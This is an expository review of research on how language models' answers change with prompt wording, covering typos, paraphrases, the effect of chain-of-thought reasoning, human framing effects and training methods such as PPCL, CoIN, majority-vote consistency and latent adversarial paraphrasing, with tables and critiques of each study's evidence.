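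Reasoning therefore shrinks the effect of wording by the factor $1-b-c$, as long as it doesn't also widen the gap between $m_1$ and $m_2$, which it might do if one wording leads to less checking than another.

### Misspelled prompts

*Brittlebench* includes a direct test of whether reasoning makes models less sensitive. The team ran Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks with and without chain-of-thought prompting, and damaged the questions with typos, deleted stopwords or extra spaces.

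| | Unaltered questions (%) | Altered questions (%) | Loss (points) | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain of thought | 92.00 | 89.21 | 2.79 | 35% |
| With chain of thought | 93.02 | 90.64 | 2.38 | 34% |

Chain of thought reduced the loss by 0.41 points, or about 15%. The effect is statistically significant, but the last column suggests a modest interpretation, because damaging the text raised the number of errors by about a third both with and without chain of thought. Chain of thought made the model slightly more accurate in general, and the loss shrank in roughly the same proportion.

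Thinking can correct a much larger share of ordinary errors. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested GPT-5 on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. With thinking off, the model made 47 errors. With thinking on, it corrected 38 of these and made 3 new ones. If it corrected misreadings as often, the factor $1-b-c$ would be about 0.19, and thinking would remove four-fifths of the effect of wording. In *Brittlebench* the factor was 0.85. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but it suggests that errors caused by damaged text are harder to correct by thinking than ordinary ones.

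The team also had GPT-5 rate each chain of thought from 0 to 100. Damaged questions lowered the average rating by 2 to 3 points, and chains that reached correct answers tended to get higher ratings. The team concludes that reasoning protects a model mainly when the damage hasn't spoiled the reasoning. This is plausible, but GPT-5 could see the correct answer while rating, so it may have given some chains lower ratings because they reached a wrong answer.

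Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found the opposite with a newer model. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its reasoning effort set to "none" and to "high", using 100 examples from each of four datasets. They added typos to 10% of the words, either replacing a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. Average accuracy on the clean prompts was almost the same at both settings, 90.8% at "none" and 90.5% at "high". The table shows how many points accuracy fell with each kind of typo, and a plus sign marks a gain.

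| Dataset | Wrong key, no thinking | Wrong key, thinking | Swapped letters, no thinking | Swapped letters, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 6 | 23 | +3 | 8 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

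Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, but most of the difference comes from HellaSwag. Excluding that dataset, wrong keys cause average losses of 10.3 points without thinking and 12.0 with thinking, and swapped letters cause losses of 7.7 and 9.0. On PIQA, thinking helped. With 100 questions per dataset, differences of this size could easily be chance. For example, in the same paper, GPT-4o answering directly scored 42% on clean GSM8K problems and 50% on misspelled ones, although typos should not make arithmetic easier.

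Some of the typos also changed the question, and reasoning can't recover a number that is no longer in the prompt. For example, if a swap turns 35 small cakes an hour into 53, the correct answer changes from 10 helpers to 8, so a model that answers 8 has solved the problem it was given. Across four open models, letter swaps on GSM8K turned 77% of correct answers into wrong ones when they affected a number and 33% when they didn't.

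The researchers suggest that a long chain of thought carries an early error through more steps. They didn't test this explanation on GPT-5.4, because they measured only its final answers. Their results for GPT-4o also show why the size of a drop in accuracy can be misleading. On GSM8K, swapped letters lowered the model's accuracy by 2 points when it answered directly (42% to 40%) and by 20 points with chain of thought (90% to 70%). The drop was ten times as large with chain of thought, but the model still solved far more of the misspelled problems that way.

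### Changed instructions and paraphrased questions

Typos are a narrow kind of rewording. Ku instead varied the instructions, giving eight reasoning models the same LSAT questions with three prompts. One simply asked for the answer, one described an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and one required only the letter of the correct option.

| Model | Simple request (%) | Expert and method (%) | Letter only (%) |
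|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The best models scored close to perfect under every prompt, so their scores had almost no room to vary. The two small models had plenty of room, but their averages barely changed. On a shorter test of 77 questions, the 8B model had scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the same three prompts. That 17-point gap could have been mistaken for an effect of wording, but it disappeared with more questions.

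Averages were again stable even though individual answers changed. When Ku shuffled the answer options, GPT-5's result changed on 5 of the 1,037 questions and the 7B model's on 308. But even without shuffling, the 7B model gave the same answer in all five attempts at an identical prompt on only 35% of questions, compared with 93% for GPT-5. Much of the change in the 7B model's results after shuffling was therefore probably sampling noise.

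The study shows that reasoning models can be stable under different instructions, but it doesn't show that reasoning causes this stability. Ku compared thinking and non-thinking modes under a single prompt and never ran all three prompts with thinking off. He also left the questions unchanged.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, reworded the task itself and compared the two modes. Their models score a robot's progress on a task from 1 to 5, based on frames from a video. Developers can use this score as a reward when training the robot. The video stays the same while the description of the goal changes, for example from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". A reversal occurs when the video gets a failing score (1 or 2) with one description and a passing score (4 or 5) with another.

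Their checks on premises 2 and 3 are better than most. Three models screened the paraphrases, and any one could reject a paraphrase. Human annotators then checked a sample of 169 paraphrases that passed and found a change of meaning in only one. In a separate test, the researchers repeated the same request ten times. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across repeats and 0.52 across paraphrases, so sampling noise can't explain most of the variation.

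Switching reasoning on made GPT-5.1 more stable, with fewer reversals and smaller errors, but it made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less stable and much less accurate. Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 3 Flash also produced more reversals with reasoning, although their accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5.1, the model that reasoning helped, was less stable than Claude in the main results. It had reversals on 15–30% of the videos, compared with 5–16% for Claude, depending on the kind of paraphrase.

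This result calls for caution. The benchmark contains 2,390 videos, but the published reversal rates match fractions with denominators of 118, 167 and 140 for the three kinds of paraphrase, which suggests that the rates come from about 425 videos. The researchers also don't give separate repeat-test figures for the versions with reasoning. If reasoning makes a model's scores vary more from run to run, it will produce more reversals without making the model more sensitive to wording. Judging a robot's progress from pictures also depends less on long deductions than solving a mathematics problem does.

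*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five frontier models in instant and thinking modes. Consistency across paraphrases was between 0.90 and 1.00 for every model in both modes, so thinking had little room to reduce sensitivity to wording. But in a test of demographic differences, three of the five models had inconsistency rates of 0.20 to 0.30 in instant mode, and thinking lowered these rates substantially. The researchers used the lightest thinking setting each company offered, so the results may not apply to longer reasoning.

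The benefit can also depend on the language of the prompt. *From Reasoning Depth to Reasoning Breadth* (2026), a test of associative reasoning, found that thinking raised every model's accuracy in English but helped much less in Chinese, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with thinking than without.

These comparisons don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models more or less sensitive. The newest frontier models compared, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer their developers' latest. Newer models may be less sensitive, but higher accuracy alone wouldn't show it. GPT-5.4 was equally accurate on clean prompts in both modes, but its accuracy on misspelled prompts may still have differed between them. A developer could provide better evidence in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, by giving scores for several wordings with repeated runs,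 as NVIDIA did for the instructions around its benchmark questions.

### Changing the chain of thought itself

Some experiments change the model's reasoning instead of the question. von Recum and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine had solved. They cut each model's chain of thought at one of five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through, changed what the model had written so far, and let it continue eight times. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer.

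Six of the seven changes affected only the latest step. In three of these, the researchers filled the step with random characters, replaced it with a Wikipedia paragraph, or replaced it with the start of reasoning about another topic. In the other three, they added a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, or a correct step by another model. For the seventh change, an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, paraphrased everything written up to that point.

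The models usually recovered from the noise and the errors. In one example, a paragraph about slavery and the American Constitution was inserted while the model was working on a problem about a two-digit number. The model wrote "Wait, hold on", called the paragraph irrelevant and returned to the problem. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps in a row, while smaller models recovered less well. Changes near the start did more damage than later ones, as the case against long reasoning would predict.

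To recover from the Wikipedia paragraph, the median model wrote about 158% more than in its original chain of thought. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so its results may reflect a measurement problem, and they distort the published averages.

Paraphrasing was supposed to preserve the meaning, but it reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, though most models still solved most of the problems. It also shortened the reasoning of seven of the nine models. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to missing expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check". A classifier labeled 15.3% of sentences as expressing doubt in ordinary chains of thought, compared with 6.8% in the paraphrased text and 7.6% in what the models wrote next. After the other changes, doubt rose sharply, then returned to normal within about five sentences.

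Expressing doubt could help because the word "wait" often comes before a correction in training text. Writing it therefore makes a correction more likely, including a return to the original question. Von Recum and colleagues tested this on the logic problems by adding "Wait" straight after each change. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, in the share of problems on which the models were robust.

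| Change to the chain of thought | Gain from "Wait", early change (10%) | Gain from "Wait", late change (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of unrelated reasoning | 20.5 | 6.7 |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Paraphrase | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Random characters | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| False fact | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Wrong step | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Correct step by another model | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Adding "Wait" helped most when the model was about to continue with the wrong topic. It did little for false facts and wrong steps, perhaps because the models usually detected those without it. The 3-point gain after an early paraphrase is consistent with missing doubt being part of the problem, but doesn't show that it was the main cause.

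The paraphrase differed from the other changes in more than its level of doubt. It replaced the whole chain of thought so far, while the others affected one step. It also changed the style of the opening, in one case from "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" to "To solve this problem, I need to find". In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, an opening such as "Okay" was enough to trigger more checking in similar models. The paraphrase may therefore have led the models to work more directly. A useful control would remove only the doubtful sentences, or keep them and paraphrase everything else.

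Such a paraphrase also may not preserve meaning. "Let me check whether this is right" is an instruction the model writes for itself, and deleting it changes what the model does next, even if every mathematical statement is kept. The researchers compared 100 paraphrases with their originals by hand and judged that the content was the same, but the text guides the model's reasoning as well as stating the mathematics.

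The difference between these results and the typo experiments may depend on whether the model can still find the correct information. In the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, the original question remained in the prompt, so a model that detected a problem could reread it. When the prompt itself contains a wrong number or an ambiguous phrase, rereading it may not help. Doubt can still lead the model to notice that something looks odd, but it doesn't provide the missing fact.

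### People and premise 1

Premise 1, that a reasoner's answer depends only on the content of the problem, is false for people. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked one group to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths, so that under the first program 400 people would die. Only 22% of that group chose it.

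These choices violate what Tversky and Kahneman later called "invariance", the principle that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. They presented it as a requirement of rational choice that people often fail to meet. Critics, including the psychologist David Mandel, dispute premise 2 here as well. They have argued that some people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions are not equivalent.

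Phrasing affects arithmetic too. In a 1983 study, Tom Hudson showed young children pictures with more birds than worms. Only about a quarter of the kindergarten children answered correctly when asked how many more birds than worms there were, but nearly all of them did when asked how many birds wouldn't get a worm if each bird tried to get one. Both questions have the same answer, but the second suggests a method, matching each bird with a worm, so it is arguably easier, just as a word problem is easier when the formula is supplied.

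People and models probably have different weak points. *Brittlebench* cites research in which distractions that carry meaning disrupted people's reasoning more than purely perceptual ones. A typo is mostly a perceptual nuisance to a person, but it can break a familiar word into rare tokens for a language model. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, swapped letters cut Qwen3.5-9B's score on GSM8K from 84.5% to 56.9%, while filler words such as "um" left it at 84.0%. To show whether people or models are more sensitive overall, a study would have to give both the same rewrites.

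Premise 1 can still hold as a standard for an ideal reasoner. In that case, a model whose answers change with the wording falls short of the ideal, as people do, but it may still be reasoning.

Sensitivity to wording can show a lack of reliability, which is different from a lack of ability. A person who can multiply two-digit numbers sometimes gets one wrong, and we don't usually conclude that they can't multiply. GPT-3.5-turbo's solve rate on the first wording of the cake problem was 20%, no better than random guessing among the five options. The model therefore showed no sign of an ability that it seemed to have with the second wording.

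Solving a problem in one wording doesn't show that a model has the underlying ability, because it might have relied on a familiar phrase or remembered a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues argue that their models' reasoning was intact because accuracy recovered fully when they restored the original tokens. But restoring the tokens recreates the original prompt, so the recovery shows only that the models could solve the problems in their original wording. Stronger evidence would be success across many independent wordings and with new numbers, with only occasional failures that follow no clear pattern. If a model instead fails whenever a rewrite removes a particular cue, such as a familiar function name or the usual form of a famous puzzle, a missing ability is the better explanation.

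## Training models to give the same answer

Standard training doesn't directly reward a model for answering two wordings of a question the same way. Researchers have tried to change that by training on many wordings, by penalizing differences between a model's answers or internal states, and by training against the most damaging wording.

### Many wordings of each question

The simplest remedy is to add training data without changing the training objective. Developers write several templates, which are fixed text with gaps for the contents of a question, and train the model on every question in every template. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, show one question in eight templates. In the question, someone's view of a movie screen was blocked, and the model has to choose whether this was because the couple behind were whispering or because a tall person was sitting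 in front. The model has to pick the most plausible cause in one template and the more likely continuation of a sentence in another.

If $q_1,\dots,q_K$ are the versions of a question and $y$ is the reference answer, the loss is the one for supervised fine-tuning, averaged over the versions:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}-\log P_\theta(y\mid q_k)$$

If training succeeds completely, the model's answers also agree with one another, but the objective never compares one version with another.

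### A penalty for different answers

Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, added a direct comparison. They designed their method, PPCL, for voice assistants. Given the request "wake me up at five am this week", the model has to identify the intent (setting an alarm) and label the time and the date. Each training example pairs a request in its original words, $x_c$, with an altered version, $x_p$, and the loss is

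$$\lambda_1\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x_c)\big]+\lambda_2\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x_p)\big]+\lambda_3\,\text{JS}(p_c,p_p)$$

The first two terms are cross-entropy losses, which reward the right answer in each wording. The third is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between $p_c$ and $p_p$, the probabilities that the model gives to the possible outputs in the two wordings. With $m=(p_c+p_p)/2$,

$$\text{JS}(p_c,p_p)=\frac12\sum p_c\log\frac{p_c}{m}+\frac12\sum p_p\log\frac{p_p}{m}$$

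This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log 2\approx0.69$, when they don't overlap at all.

Qiang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, with different parts of this objective. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy in identifying intents each version recovered.

| Alteration | Accuracy lost without a remedy | Recovered by the divergence penalty | Recovered by cross-entropy on altered requests | Recovered by both |
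|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that sound alike | 16.7% | 5% | 46% | 47% |
| Synonyms | 13.9% | 13% | 60% | 73% |
| Paraphrases | 8.6% | 9% | 31% | 57% |

The penalty did little unless the model also learned the right answers to the altered requests. Adding roughly ten times as many altered requests, with no penalty, recovered 45%, 71% and 57%, almost the same as the full method, so the penalty was mainly a substitute for more data in this experiment.

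### Why agreement is not correctness

The weakness of a penalty for disagreement is easiest to see in a question with two options, A and B, where A is correct. The table gives the probability that each of three hypothetical models assigns to A under each of two wordings of the question.

| Model | A in wording 1 | A in wording 2 | Divergence | Average cross-entropy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
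| Always answers B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 4.61 | 0 of 2 |
| Changes its answer | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.148 | 0.51 | 1 of 2 |
| Right, but less sure in wording 2 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.098 | 0.18 | 2 of 2 |

If the training objective only penalized divergence between a model's answers to different wordings of a question, a model that always answers "B" would satisfy it perfectly. That model would score 25% on a four-option exam where each option is correct equally often.

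Divergence also doesn't show which wording's probability should change. The second model could reach zero divergence by raising 0.40 to 0.90, or by lowering 0.90 to 0.40, which would make both answers wrong. Adding cross-entropy favors the first option, because the lowering would increase cross-entropy from 0.51 to 0.92.

A model that gives the right answer with certainty in every wording has zero divergence between wordings. When the right answers are available, the penalty therefore adds no requirement beyond cross-entropy, although it may help the model learn from less data. Comparing wordings is more useful when nobody knows the right answers.

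### Learning from the majority answer

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, developed a method for that case. The model answers each question in between 4 and 15 templates. If more than half of the answers agree, the majority answer $c^*$ takes the place of the missing reference answer. The method then divides the wordings into a set $T$, which voted for $c^*$ with the most confidence, and a set $S$, which contains the rest. For a question with $V$ wordings, the loss is

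$$\frac{\lambda}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}-\log P_\theta(c^*\mid q_v)+\frac{w}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\text{KL}(p_s\,\|\,\bar p_T)+\beta\,\text{JS}(\{p_t\}_{t\in T})$$

The first term makes the majority answer more probable in every wording. The second uses KL, a one-directional measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, to pull the probabilities for each wording in $S$ toward $\bar p_T$, the average over the confident majority. The third keeps the probabilities within that majority close to one another. If every wording already gives the same answer confidently, only the first and third terms apply. If there is no majority, the method skips the question, so it does not train on some of the questions where wording matters most.

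Across 11 datasets, agreement between templates rose by 11.6% on average, and F1, an accuracy measure that counts both missed and false labels, rose by 8.9%. An earlier method called swarm distillation, which pulls the model's answers to all wordings toward their average, slightly lowered agreement in the same tests. Most of the gain in F1 came from the majority answers, since the first term alone raised F1 by 8.4%. When Hejabi and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations, so the benefit extended beyond the training questions.

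The majority answer can be wrong. If a model answers 8, 8, 8 and 10 to four wordings of the cake problem, where the correct answer is 10, this method teaches it to replace its only correct answer. Suppose a question has two options and five wordings, and the model's answers are independent. A model that is right 70% of the time will have a correct majority 84% of the time, but one that is right 40% of the time will have a correct majority only 32% of the time. Real answers to the same question are not independent, so voting helps less than this when the model is usually right. F1 improved on 9 of the 11 datasets, which suggests that these models' majorities were right more often than not.

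### Moving equivalent prompts closer together

A model could also learn to represent two wordings of a prompt the same way internally. At each token, it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which it uses to predict what comes next. *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024) introduced CoIN, a training method meant to bring the hidden states of equivalent prompts closer together.

As Sadrieh and Štefánik applied it, CoIN compares four prompts at a time. The anchor is question 1 in template A, and its positive match is question 1 in template B. The negatives are question 2, which has a different answer, in template A and in a third template, C. If $h$ is the anchor's hidden state, $h^+$ the positive's and $h^-$ a negative's, the loss added to cross-entropy is

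$$-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_{h^-}e^{\text{sim}(h,h^-)/\tau}}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is 0.05. If the similarity is 0.9 with the positive and 0.8 and 0.5 with the negatives, the loss is 0.13. If the model groups prompts by template instead, so that the first negative has a similarity of 0.95, the loss rises to 1.31. The negative in template A therefore matters most, because it shares the anchor's wording but not its meaning.

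According to Hejabi and colleagues, CoIN raised accuracy on altered instructions by an average of 2.5% over continued instruction tuning. *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* includes a plot in which the hidden states for different versions of an instruction are much closer together after training. However, these hidden states are taken at the last token of the output, after the model has processed the answer, so the plot doesn't show that the model represents the versions alike before it answers.

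### The methods side by side

In September 2026, Sadrieh and Štefánik published a comparison of multi-template training, PPCL and CoIN under the same conditions. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, all open base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. For the two 8B models they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The 48 training datasets covered tasks such as question answering, summarization and sentiment analysis. The 11 test datasets covered different tasks, including deciding whether one sentence follows from another and which event caused another.

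They tested three schedules for multi-template training, which differ in what goes into a batch, the group of examples that the model processes together. The first shuffled all questions and templates. The second put every template of a question into the same batch. The third used one template per batch, so the model saw a question's other templates in other batches.

The main score, Rouge-L, measures how closely the model's output matches the words of the reference answer. Each cell in the table shows the average score over all templates, then the score with the worst template for each dataset. The last column shows the gap between the best and worst templates divided by the average score, using the means over the four models.

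| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.639 / 0.519 | 56% |
| All templates, shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.642 / 0.458 | 45% |
| All templates of a question in one batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.648 / 0.464 | 40% |
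| One template per batch | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 | 42% |
| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.649 / 0.470 | 47% |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.643 / 0.530 | 43% |

Sadrieh and Štefánik report that a gap remains with every method. It is 57% for the baseline, which uses one template per dataset, and 40–47% for the methods meant to improve on it, which is still large.

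The small models gained most. On Llama 3.2 1B, using one template per batch raised the worst-template score from 0.210 to 0.363. Five passes through the single-template data raised it only to 0.242, so more training alone doesn't explain the gain. On Llama 3.1 8B, every schedule with several templates lowered the worst-template score. CoIN was the only method to raise it, from 0.519 to 0.530. CoIN also had the highest average on Qwen3-8B.

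Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend trying one template per batch or shuffling before adding a penalty. They argue that putting all templates of a question in one batch underperforms and narrows the gap mainly by lowering the best scores. Their results only partly support this. On both small models, the single-batch schedule had the highest worst-template score of all, and most of its improvement over the baseline came from raising that score.

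*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), makes a different recommendation based on the same four models and mostly the same data. It found that shuffling gave the best average of the three schedules on every model except Llama 3.2 1B. The significance tests in both studies resample the test questions but don't measure how much the scores would change if the researchers trained each model again, so small differences between schedules may not be reliable.

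### How much of the gap is wording

The worst template is picked for each dataset based on the results, so the gap is sensitive to chance. CB, one of the test datasets, has 56 questions and 15 templates. If a model had a 60% chance of answering each question correctly whatever the template, its best and worst templates would still differ by about 23 points. Three of the 11 datasets have no more than 104 questions, and each counts as much as HellaSwag, which has 10,003.

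The templates also differ in the output they require. On CB and the three versions of ANLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, only 8 of the 15 templates share the same answer words. A model can score badly on a template that requires an unfamiliar label, even if it could answer the same question with familiar labels.

Sadrieh and Štefánik also scored the models by taking the given option with the highest probability as the answer. With this scoring, the gap for one template per batch on Qwen3-8B was 7 points instead of 30. The thesis attributes the smaller gap to a ceiling on scores, but average accuracy was only about 50%, and random guessing would give about 42%. It's unclear whether the smaller gap reflects greater stability or a test that barely separates good answers from guesses.

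Sadrieh also compared the gap between the best and worst template for a whole dataset with the average gap on individual questions. The dataset gap was 54% smaller on average, because different templates were worst for different questions. Choosing a better template for the whole dataset wouldn't fix these question-specific failures.

### Conflicting updates

Training adjusts each of a model's parameters using a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss fastest. Sadrieh and Štefánik computed a separate gradient for each template on the two Llama models. For 57% of the trainable parameters in the 1B model and 64% in the 8B model, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs. The researchers attribute the results of the all-in-one-batch schedule to these sign conflicts. Averaging the gradients cancelled 18–20% of their size. Conflicts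 were most common in the earliest layers, which are closest to the surface text.

These percentages overstate how much the gradients conflict. Suppose two templates have gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) for two parameters. Their signs conflict on half of the parameters, but their average is (3, 0), which is only about 5% shorter than either gradient. With five templates and random signs, about 94% of parameters would have a conflict. The gradients in this study mostly agreed, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.54.

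Sadrieh and Štefánik also don't report how often different questions in the same template conflict, which would show whether this level of conflict is unusual. Using one template per batch doesn't remove the conflict, because if one batch raises a parameter and the next lowers it, much of the change still cancels out. This cancellation may be useful, since the change that remains is what the templates have in common.

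Sadrieh's thesis tests more directly whether conflicting gradients contribute to sensitivity. His method, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest 20% of each template's gradient, picks the direction with the larger total for each parameter, and averages only the gradients that point that way. If four templates give +3, +2, +1 and −2 for a parameter, the ordinary average is +1, while Prompt-TIES gives +2. Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variance between templates on individual questions for the two small models, but had no advantage for the 8B models trained with LoRA. This is the best evidence that conflicting gradients contribute to sensitivity, though it applies only to very small models.

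A question that the model gets wrong in every template has zero variance, so Sadrieh leaves such questions out. But a question solved in 1 of 10 templates still has the same variance (0.09) as one solved in 9 of 10. Lower variance is therefore an improvement only if accuracy does not fall. Accuracy fell on Llama 3.2 1B but not on Qwen3-0.6B.

### Why the penalties did not generalize

PPCL reduced divergence on the kinds of question used in training, but not on new tasks. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 1B. The first column uses new examples from the training datasets, with templates used in training, and the other columns use the test datasets.

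| Training | Divergence, familiar tasks | Divergence, new tasks | Average score, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.109 | 0.070 | 0.479 |
| All templates, shuffled | 0.032 | 0.084 | 0.531 |
| One template per batch | 0.033 | 0.080 | 0.534 |
| PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 | 0.531 |
| CoIN | 0.050 | 0.073 | 0.511 |

PPCL had the lowest divergence on familiar tasks and the highest on new ones. Training on several templates had already cut divergence on familiar tasks by more than two-thirds, so the penalty could reduce it only a little further. The baseline had the lowest divergence on new tasks but also the lowest average score, which shows that a model's answers can be consistent without being correct.

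Strengthening the penalty for disagreement did not solve the problem. On Qwen3-0.6B, results were stable for penalty weights between 0.1 and 10. At 100, accuracy fell on every measure, with the average score dropping from 0.509 to 0.353 and the worst-template score from 0.359 to 0.110.

CoIN also achieved its immediate goal of making models represent versions of the same question more similarly than different questions. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the gap between these two similarities. At the last token of the answer, where training applies the loss, the gap was 0.74–0.79 for CoIN and at most 0.063 for the other methods. At the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, CoIN's advantage in this gap was at most about 0.03 on the Qwen models, and on the Llama models its gap was smaller than that of the strongest multi-template schedule.

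The choice of negatives is a likely explanation. The positive pair shares an answer, and the negatives have a different one. Once the text includes the answer, the model can separate the two groups by the answer alone, without recognizing that two questions are equivalent.

Sadrieh tried to prevent this shortcut by applying the loss at the last token of the prompt. The difference at that token rose to 0.61 on both small models, but the average score fell by 0.4 points on Llama 3.2 1B and 4.4 points on Qwen3-0.6B, and sensitivity did not improve. Similar hidden states before the answer may therefore accompany robustness without causing it.

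These results are compatible with those of Qiang and colleagues, who trained and tested on the same kind of voice request. A company that knows which task its model will perform could still benefit from PPCL. Other versions of these penalties might also do better, since the comparison included only one on outputs and one on hidden states. Sadrieh and Štefánik also used CoIN's settings from the original paper without tuning them, and tuned the weight of PPCL's penalty only on the two smallest models.

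### Whether this applies to reasoning models

The comparison is weak evidence about reasoning models. All four models learned to give short answers, mostly a label or one of a few options, with no chain of thought. Much of what they learned was probably the expected format. Before training, the Llama models scored 0.05–0.06, largely because they didn't follow the format. Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.660 with four worked examples in the prompt, more than the 0.634 it scored after training on one template per dataset. A reasoning model has usually already learned to follow instructions, so it has less to gain from learning the format.

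The templates also vary only the text around the question. NVIDIA made similar changes to the instructions for three reasoning models, and average scores varied by less than 2 points. An estimated gap of 40% is therefore probably too high for current reasoning models.

PPCL's way of comparing outputs is poorly suited to long responses. Two responses of different lengths don't match up token by token, so for paraphrases the method first averages the model's probabilities over all positions in the response. This discards the order of the tokens, so "14" and "41", written one digit per token, have the same average. Averaging also shrinks the effect of any single token. If two 500-token chains of thought differ only in the token that gives the final answer, their averages differ in one part in 500, and the divergence is about $0.69/500=0.0014$ even though the final answers are different. PPCL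 would need a different comparison before it could work on long reasoning.

Neither study tested reinforcement learning, the main method for training reasoning models. Multi-template training would be easy to add to it, since each wording of a problem can be a separate prompt with the same verifiable reward. The reward would still train the model toward the correct result, as cross-entropy does here. It is unclear whether robustness learned this way would carry over to new kinds of problems, and the failure of PPCL and CoIN to generalize is a reason for doubt.

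### Training against the worst rewrite

Averaging over wordings can hide a serious failure. If the losses for four wordings are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, the average is 0.58, and a model could lower it by improving on any of them. A stricter objective counts only the worst one:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_{q'\in R(q)}-\log P_\theta\big(a(q)\mid q'\big)\Big]$$

As before, $R(q)$ is the set of meaning-preserving rewrites and $a(q)$ is the correct answer. The inner step finds the rewrite with the highest loss, and the outer step trains the model on it. The inner step is hard because $R(q)$ is enormous and the loss doesn't change smoothly when one word is changed at a time.

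Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, avoid searching through text. Their method, *latent adversarial paraphrasing* (LAP), adds a shift $\delta$ to the hidden states in one layer of the model and treats the result as a continuous paraphrase. If $J_0$ is the loss on the reference answer without the shift and $J_\delta$ is the loss with it, the inner step solves

$$\max_\delta\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad|J_\delta-J_0|\le\varepsilon$$

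The inner step looks for the largest shift that changes the loss by no more than $\varepsilon$. To enforce this limit, the algorithm adds a penalty to the inner objective and raises the penalty's weight whenever the change in loss exceeds $\varepsilon$. The outer step then holds the shift fixed and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce $J_\delta$.

Conversely, ordinary latent adversarial training limits the size of the shift and looks for the one that increases the loss most, which is a true min-max problem. LAP's inner step maximizes distance instead, so it finds the worst case only if distance is a good stand-in for harm.

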